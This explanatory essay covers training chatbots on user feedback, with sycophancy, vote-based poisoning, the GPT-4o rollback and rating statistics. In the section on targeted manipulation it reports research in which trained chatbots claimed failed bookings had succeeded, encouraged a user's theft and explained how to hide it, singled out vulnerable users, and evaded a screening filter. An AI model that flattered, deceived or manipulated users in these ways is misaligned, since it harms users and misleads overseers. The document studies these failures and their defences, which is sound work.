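In WebShop, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. If an agent promised to cancel a flight but cancelled the wrong one, or none, the customer would have no way of knowing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the strict reader judged their closing messages.

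About 80 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures: 185 of 232 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 170 of 212 for the smaller model. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer mistakenly called the result perfect and thanked it. The reader correctly identified the customer's satisfaction, scoring the conversation 100 with 99 per cent confidence.

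Approval can even be a sign of failure. Before any training, the reader found approval after 6 per cent of completed airline tasks and 30 per cent of failed ones. Some airline tasks require refusing the customer's request, and customers probably rarely approve of that. Retail customers were much better judges, approving of 50 per cent of completed tasks and 6 per cent of failed ones.

After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model completed 4 per cent of exam tasks, down from 23. Customers thanking the model for failed work doesn't explain the whole decline, because training on true outcomes also lowered the figure, to 13 per cent. About three quarters of the lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other work. With only three runs for each training signal, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance. The difference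 was clearest on airline tasks, where the model completed 35 per cent after learning from true outcomes and 2 per cent after learning from customers. The smaller model did no worse overall after learning from customers (15 per cent) than after learning from true outcomes (13 per cent).

Real people also approve of work that fails the official check. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customer in an earlier version of the test. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, so their verdicts hardly distinguished the two groups. Some participants may have been right, because the score requires an exact match with one expected database state and later audits found faults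 in the scoring. The others would have needed to see the booking or order before judging, as in the hindsight experiments described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about Kongsilp's results, which come entirely from simulated users. A customer simulated by GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for real people, so real users may give fewer polite false approvals than Kongsilp's simulated users did. A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

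Kongsilp also designed the WebShop user and chose how often it would give up politely. The labelling guide for the strict reader included an example almost identical to the loafers reply, which partly explains its improvement on such replies. Most conditions had only three to five runs. Larger models may be better judges of their own work, but they may not be much better at reading politeness. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data read about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

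### Votes that plant false claims

Some users want the system to learn something false. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could give feedback that changed what a model stated as fact. They tested invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits on models with 7 billion parameters. On two-choice questions about an imaginary animal, the share of false answers rose from 5 to 65 per cent. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks could miss the damage.

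The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, not on their share of the total. Even when honest ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1, the model chose false financial claims 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings provide little protection because they concern other subjects. Obscure topics are therefore the most exposed. If only 20 honest users ask about a company's shares, for example, 200 malicious votes outnumber them ten to one, even though they make up a tiny fraction of all feedback.

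Planting facts was much harder when the model had to write its own answers. At most of the vote volumes tested, it reverted to its earlier answers. When half of 10,000 votes were malicious, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was easier to encourage, probably because the model could already write it, and appeared in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions. A second training method had a much weaker effect on the two-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues didn't test a commercial product, and companies may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't see.

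### Defences against organised votes

One defence is to limit how many votes each account can cast. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines this for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. If an attacker needs N votes and each account can cast m, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per vote + fixed costs,

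where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If accounts cost $3 each, an attacker who needs 1,000 votes pays $3 for accounts when there is no limit and $300 when the limit is ten votes. Requiring a phone number or an established login raises the cost per account, but it may also change who takes part and how they behave. The limit itself affects honest users too. The paper suggests the median number of actions per user as a possible limit, which would restrict up to half of them.

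The developer can also look for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. The paper's test wrongly flags about one honest user in 100, or about 10,000 people in a product with a million honest voters. Attackers can avoid detection by voting like everyone else on matters they don't care about, and wealthy attackers can pay real people to vote.

A more robust way of combining votes limits how much any one account can change the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each person's preferences separately and combines them using medians. Suppose five users want a chatbot's warmth set at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the last one asks for 100 instead, the average rises from 5 to 23.6 but the median stays at 5. This protects against exaggeration by a few people, but not against someone who controls most of the accounts.

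Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts, requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula it uses to predict a rating:

r = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note).

Here μ is the overall average, i(user) is how generous the rater is, f(user) is the rater's viewpoint and f(note) is the note's slant. The last term explains most of a note's support when only one political side likes it. If both sides like it, slant can't explain the ratings, so i(note), the note's general appeal, has to be high. X shows a note as helpful only when i(note) passes a threshold, typically 0.40, so a thousand votes from like-minded accounts may help a note less than a few from both sides.

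An attacker can fake this agreement with accounts that appear to hold different views. In simulations using X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten extra ratings could move as many as 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 a note, without accounting for X's other safeguards. X now also calculates a score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the overall one. If only a random 1 per cent of accounts could rate a given note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000.

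An AI developer could similarly compare the ratings that users volunteer with ratings from users chosen at random. Requiring agreement among raters is harder, because thousands of people may rate the same note but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. The developer would first have to group answers that make the same claim, and an attacker may still be the only person rating an obscure claim.

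Another approach is to give more weight to users with a reliable record. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from their past ratings. When the researchers replaced the ratings of 1,000 people with random, partisan or always-positive ones, a randomly chosen honest rater got a higher reliability score than a corrupted one 96 per cent of the time. But all the raters in this test had at least 50 past ratings, and most chatbot users leave far fewer.

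A developer can check facts without identifying the attacker. Votes can influence tone and layout while other evidence determines whether an answer is true. A security scanner can reject unsafe code however many people liked it, and a booking database shows whether the agent cancelled the flight. These checks also catch polite and mistaken approval, and Kongsilp recommends mixing verified outcomes into the training data wherever they exist. But many answers, such as advice on a difficult conversation with a relative, can't be checked this way. Automatic checks can also be wrong, as the disputed customer-service scores show, so a developer still needs people to review a sample of the cases where users and the check disagree.

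## Training a system to win approval

Feedback can also mislead when users are sincere and understand what they are rating. Suppose someone shrinks a borrowed jumper, returns it without mentioning the damage and asks a chatbot why the owner is angry. One answer explains how the owner probably feels and suggests an apology. Another says that accidents happen and the owner is overreacting. If the user prefers the second answer and gives it a thumbs-up, the rating accurately reflects their preference. But a developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings teaches it to tell users that their friends are overreacting.

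This is sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The argument that training on approval produces it has three premises:

- Users give higher ratings to some answers that serve them worse.
- The system sometimes writes such answers, so training can pick them out and make them more common.
- Nothing else in training or testing pushes back hard enough.

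If the system can also tell which users reward flattery, training can teach it to flatter those users and stay candid with everyone else.

Flattery can be rare at the start. Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and the reward model scores every flattering answer slightly above every candid one. The developer follows Meta's procedure of having the chatbot write four answers and training on the best. At least one of the four flatters with probability

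1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 per cent,

so if the next version imitates the chosen answers perfectly, 19 per cent of its answers will flatter. One round later the figure is 56 per cent, and after a third round it is 96. How strongly users prefer flattery doesn't enter the calculation, because picking the best answer depends only on the order of the scores. In practice, other rewards and the penalty for drifting from the original model slow this down or stop it, so a great deal depends on how the developer weights them.

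### What users approve of

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what people think of advice that takes their side. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

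| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The advice was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the flattering one.

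Asking users whether an answer was honest wouldn't solve the problem, because participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest" and also rated them higher on integrity.

Being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology was due. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had agreed that it was. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as an enjoyment of flattery. This hardly matters for training, since the agreeable answer gets more reward either way.

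The same work shows that such answers are common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

*Who's in Charge?* examines what people approve of outside the laboratory. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They flagged interactions in which Claude risked distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over their personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

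The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. When users had apparently come to believe something false, approval was again above average. When they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgement, approval was well below average, probably because many of them said they regretted it. Users seem to have approved of harmful conversations unless they noticed the harm, much like the shoppers who rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought.

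These ratings apply to entire conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. People who dislike a chatbot also tend to leave early, so long, intimate conversations may come mostly from people who already liked it. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

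### Turning up the weight on hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer gives approval more weight. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much predicted hearts counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

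| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Acceptable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users leave hearts on only 0.1 per cent of messages, so a 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent.

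The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. On the standard reading of such scores, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

With a gap of 0.25, annotators would therefore prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 0.07, about 52 per cent. The loss is noticeable at the higher weight but small at the lower one, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance.

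Most of the change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" became repetitive only at the highest weight. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it useful mainly for tone and style. They didn't measure sycophancy directly, so the experiment shows that the chatbot became warmer and somewhat less helpful, but not that it became less honest.

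Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to retention, measured by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. If 30 per cent of users normally stay, 8 per cent higher odds would mean 31.6 per cent stay.

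The link between hearts and retention doesn't justify much optimism about training on hearts. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to return. The most heavily trained version also raised the rate of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, at 8 per cent for every 10 points, that increase would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02 per cent.

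### The GPT-4o update

Meta kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7, but adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts reduced helpfulness from 70 to 54 per cent of the total. OpenAI described a similar dilution when it explained its GPT-4o update, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. It says the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and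 thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful when combined. Suppose the primary reward is 0.20 higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward is 0.50 higher for the flattering one.

| Change | Candid answer's advantage from the primary reward | Flattering answer's advantage from thumbs | Winner |
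|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs get a quarter of the weight | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.150 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | Candid |
| New data shrink the primary reward's preference to 0.15 | 0.150 | 0 | Candid |
| Both | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.113 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | Flattering |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both. OpenAI published no weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs-based reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on user approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, though the size of that contribution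 remains uncertain.

OpenAI's experience with its new model is stronger evidence on the premise that nothing else counteracts the pull toward approval. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users appeared to like the model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, reports that people also came back to it more often. But the A/B tests counted thumbs ratings, the same signal used in the new reward.

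Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

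OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including problems with personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is hard to quantify. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

### User signals after the rollback

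OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

But return visits can reward flattery too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to come back to the sycophantic chatbot. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Times* investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI before the April update and favoured the version the company had to withdraw. Waiting weeks for such a signal doesn't help if the chatbot keeps telling users they were right and they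 never learn otherwise.

OpenAI continued to train on user signals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. This is a narrower use of feedback than rewarding the wording of an answer, and measured correctness is a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

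*GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's finding from early A/B tests that GPT-5's main model was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69 per cent with free users and 75 per cent with paying users. The article treats this as an improvement but argues that training against sycophancy people can recognise may leave the kinds they don't notice, which are more dangerous.

Users can also push a company to make its model warmer without any training on thumbs ratings. After complaints that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it friendlier, with touches such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the announcement, in which the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The poster complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before.

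### Choosing whom to flatter

A chatbot that flatters everyone is fairly easy to spot. One that flatters only the people who reward it would be much harder to catch, because most users and testers would see nothing wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce such a chatbot. They used simulated users in four settings:

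- Users describe a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and like being encouraged.
- Users ask for help with a booking, the booking software fails, and users dislike hearing about the error.
- Users are unsure whether to try something risky, and rate the chatbot well if they try it and enjoy it.
- Users ask political questions and like answers that agree with them.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

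Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and left out the risks of dangerous activities. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people describing harmful urges. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of these vulnerable users to as little as 2 per cent. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable users as easily led and the others as independent. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful urges while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice.

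Simple arithmetic explains why a small minority can be enough. Let g be the extra rating the chatbot earns by encouraging a vulnerable user, l the rating it loses by encouraging anyone else, and p the chance that the current user is vulnerable, given everything the chatbot can see. Encouragement raises the average rating when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l).

If g and l are equal, p must exceed 50 per cent. With no information about the user, p is 2 per cent and encouragement doesn't pay. Now suppose that 90 per cent of vulnerable users mention some detail that only 1 per cent of other users mention. Among those who mention it, the share of vulnerable users is

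(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65 per cent,

so encouraging them pays. If 5 per cent of other users mention it too, the share falls to 27 per cent and encouragement no longer pays. Having few vulnerable users protects them only when the chatbot can't pick them out reliably.

Selecting only the best-rated conversations for training adds to the effect. Vulnerable users took part in 2 per cent of conversations, but if those conversations received the highest ratings, they could make up 32 per cent of the best-rated sixteenth (0.02/0.0625). Thumbs-up buttons may have a similar effect if mostly delighted users click them.

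The identifying detail can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one test, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who liked red. In another, their opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to infer who was vulnerable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

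Those figures come from a population in which half the users were vulnerable. If only 2 per cent were vulnerable and the rates stayed the same, about 93 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with users who dislike them, so training would probably make the chatbot more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of vulnerable users.

These experiments test whether a system will learn to exploit a weakness in user feedback, but not whether feedback from real users has that weakness. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful answers, and they made the booking software fail every time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters even if only a few real users reward harmful answers.

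Later evidence makes that plausible. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary adults prefer advice that takes their side, and *Who's in Charge?* found that real users approved of conversations that may have misled them. But the April update flattered users in general, so it doesn't show that a commercial product learned to single out vulnerable ones.

### Why filters and safety training fell short

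An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from learning from harmful conversations, however well users rate them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, another language model, screened the conversations before training. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and all worked less well than the researchers had expected.

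In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user never found out about the error, and the filter often missed the evasion, even though it had access to the failed booking and the researchers had explicitly told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

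For harmful urges and political questions, the filter worked as intended and left much milder conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful answers from these borderline cases. A scale of encouragement from 0 to 10 shows how this could happen. Suppose the chatbot starts at about 1 and the filter removes everything above 4. If users prefer more encouragement, the remaining conversations they rate highest will be between 3 and 4 on the scale, so each round of training makes the chatbot more encouraging. Eventually many of its answers exceed 4 and the filter discards them, but discarding an answer doesn't teach the chatbot to avoid it. One version of the filter used the rejected answers as examples to avoid, but even that didn't reliably solve the problem.

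Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when public safety datasets supplied three-quarters of the training examples, the chatbot kept encouraging harmful urges. But its scores on standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Those tests missed most of the damage. In one of them, the model is given a quiz question along with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and the test measures whether the model gives in. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same on such tests as before training. When only 2 per cent of users in training were vulnerable, there was no difference. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest that the user is easily led, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

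A developer is more likely to find the problem by checking conversations from training, where the triggers are present. In these experiments, a language model could recognise open encouragement of harmful urges but was less reliable with subtle steering. Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning helped little, because it nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

### What approval gets right

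User feedback still has value. OpenAI defends thumbs data by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Broken code, missed instructions and invented quotations annoy users and are also real faults, so in these cases the answer that wins approval is also the one that helps the user. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and that users gave hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct. Approval and benefit conflict mainly when the truth is unwelcome or the user can't check the answer.

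Leaving users out also has drawbacks. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow priorities written down by researchers, which may differ from those of the product's users. An annotator can judge whether a condolence letter is grammatical and suitably sympathetic, but only the person sending it knows whether it sounds like them. Annotation also won't reveal that users find a chatbot cold or long-winded if the guidelines don't mention coldness or length.

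Annotators usually judge answers to someone else's question, so they have less reason than users to enjoy agreement. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and rate the answer. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't tailor them to one annotator as it can to a user who has just described their life.

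Annotators can be misled too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on annotators' judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest neither reduced the share that took over nor substantially increased it. A reward like this wouldn't cause the problem by itself, but it would do little to counteract a thumbs-based reward that favoured such answers, if the developer added one.

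In their experiment, Han and colleagues added the helpfulness and heart scores together, so enough predicted hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. They suggest a stricter method for future work, which would count hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. For example, a useful answer might score 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, and an unnecessary goodbye 0.9 and 2.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the goodbye has the higher total, 1.38 to 1.11. If an answer needs a helpfulness score of at least 1.2 before its hearts count, the goodbye's total falls to 0.63. This method would protect users only from faults that the helpfulness score can detect, so advice that wrongly takes the user's side might pass easily.

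A developer could use only thumbs-down, to learn about faults without encouraging flattery, but this could still penalise good answers because people also click thumbs-down on justified refusals and unwelcome truths. A user who shrank a friend's jumper might click it when told to apologise, and in the log that click would look the same as one from a user whose code didn't run.

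## How much a thumbs-up can teach

Even if every user rated honestly and knew the outcome, the developer would still have to work out what to change in response to each thumbs-down. The difficulty depends on how much information the feedback contains.

### Bits in a rating

Information theory measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about a signal before seeing it. This quantity is the signal's entropy. For a rating that is positive with probability p, it is

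H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes-or-no rating carries at most 1 bit of information, when both answers are equally likely. If 75 per cent of ratings are positive, it carries 0.81 bits, because a thumbs-up is easier to predict. A choice among five reasons carries up to log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, and a score from 1 to 10 up to 3.3, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates. Real ratings usually carry less. If 60 per cent of users pick the same one of five reasons and the rest split evenly among the other four, the choice carries 1.8 bits.

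The figures are much smaller when averaged over all answers. If users click a thumb on 0.6 per cent of answers, as in Google's code editor, the log contains about 0.06 bits per answer, nearly all of it about whether the user clicked. Whether the thumb was up or down adds only 0.006 × 0.81 = 0.005 bits, so the developer gets about 5 bits on user satisfaction from 1,000 answers.

Mutual information is a better measure of a rating's usefulness than entropy. It is the amount by which the rating reduces uncertainty about something else, such as whether the answer was good. If users rated answers by tossing a coin, each rating would have an entropy of 1 bit, but the developer would learn nothing from it. Suppose instead that half of all answers are good and that ratings match quality, except that one in five is reversed at random. Each rating still has an entropy of 1 bit, but its mutual information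 with quality is 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits.

Training can succeed on few bits if they are the right ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training a model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for correct answers. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, over the whole run. Adjusting about 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion in the model.

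Imitating a written solution supplies far more bits than a thumbs-up does, roughly in proportion to the solution's length. But *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that only a fraction of those bits matter for the task. A written solution also contains its author's wording and layout, and nothing marks which parts made it correct. When a model is rewarded for its own attempts, only the features that lead to success correlate with higher reward. This works well in maths because the reward depends only on correctness, but thumbs-up ratings can also correlate with incidental features such as a cheerful tone.

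### How many ratings a comparison takes

Suppose 10 per cent of the ratings for a chatbot's current version are thumbs-down, and a new version would lower that to 9.5 per cent. A common rule of thumb gives the number of ratings each version needs:

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the average of the two rates and δ the difference between them. With that many ratings, a developer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.) Here n is

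16 × 0.0975 × 0.9025 / 0.005² ≈ 56,000.

If users rate 0.6 per cent of answers, each version has to give about 9.4 million answers to collect those ratings.

| Fall in the thumbs-down rate | Ratings per version | Answers per version at a 0.6% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 440 | 74,000 |
| 10% to 9% | 14,000 | 2.3 million |
| 10% to 9.5% | 56,000 | 9.4 million |

The 372 Google developers in the earlier study wrote about 36,000 messages in nine weeks. At that pace, they would need 45 years to test one version. A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could finish the test in a day by sending each version a tenth of its traffic. But if one question in a thousand is about laundry, the same test for laundry advice alone would take more than two and a half years.

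Teams with large products can therefore measure small changes in overall ratings, but they may still struggle to tell which kinds of answer improved. The rule also assumes that ratings are independent. Ten ratings from one user provide less evidence than ten from different people, so teams usually need more ratings than the rule suggests.

### When one bit is enough

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, can learn a great deal from yes-or-no feedback. The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, trains the model to show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. If an acceptance adds *a* to the reward and a rejection subtracts *b*, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*). By choosing these numbers, Cursor has in effect decided that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected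 ones. A company that considered interruptions more harmful could set both numbers to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers saw fewer unwanted ones. If they had previously accepted 30 per cent of suggestions, for example, the number they rejected fell by about 30 per cent.

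One bit of feedback can teach a lot here because Tab's central decision, whether to show a suggestion, is also a yes or no. Programmers respond to suggestions in the course of their work, and each suggestion is short, so it is clear what the response refers to. Tab also handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one in ten led to a visible suggestion, 56,000 responses would arrive in about two minutes.

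A developer could also filter the model's output without changing the model. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead changed the model so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

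Neither approach provides feedback on suggestions that nobody sees. The model gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, whether or not the programmer would have welcomed the suggestion. Cursor's training method therefore needs the model to behave somewhat randomly, so that it occasionally shows a suggestion it would otherwise withhold.

### What a thumbs-down leaves open

A chatbot's answer can fail in more ways than a code suggestion can. Suppose 40 per cent of thumbs-downs concern tone, 30 per cent a factual error, 20 per cent length and 10 per cent a refusal. A developer who sees only the thumb still has 1.8 bits of uncertainty about the reason, and a thumb can carry at most one bit. Problems with tone, accuracy and length need different changes, and a justified refusal needs none. Training on a thumbs-down makes the whole answer less likely, including the parts that were right.

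With enough ratings, a reward model can separate the causes of a rating if they vary independently. If users dislike curt answers, accurate or not, the ratings will show it. But if the chatbot's long answers are also the ones that contain safety warnings, low ratings could reflect either the length or the warnings. A chatbot trained on those ratings might drop the warnings to shorten its answers.

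Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used their planted-error experiment, described earlier, to measure how much each extra piece of information in the feedback helps a model correct an answer. The errors reversed cause and effect, left out an essential detail, swapped a name or inverted a logical condition. One altered answer recommended a database command that would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. The large and the small model revised the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

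| What the feedback contained | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Full instructions raised the share of errors the models fixed by 9 to 32 percentage points compared with working alone. Saying only that something was wrong gave about a third of that gain. A bare thumbs-down can evidently help a model that can find the mistake when it rechecks its answer. But every complaint in this experiment was true and referred to a planted error. If a real user clicked thumbs-down because of the tone, the model might search for a factual error and change something that was right.

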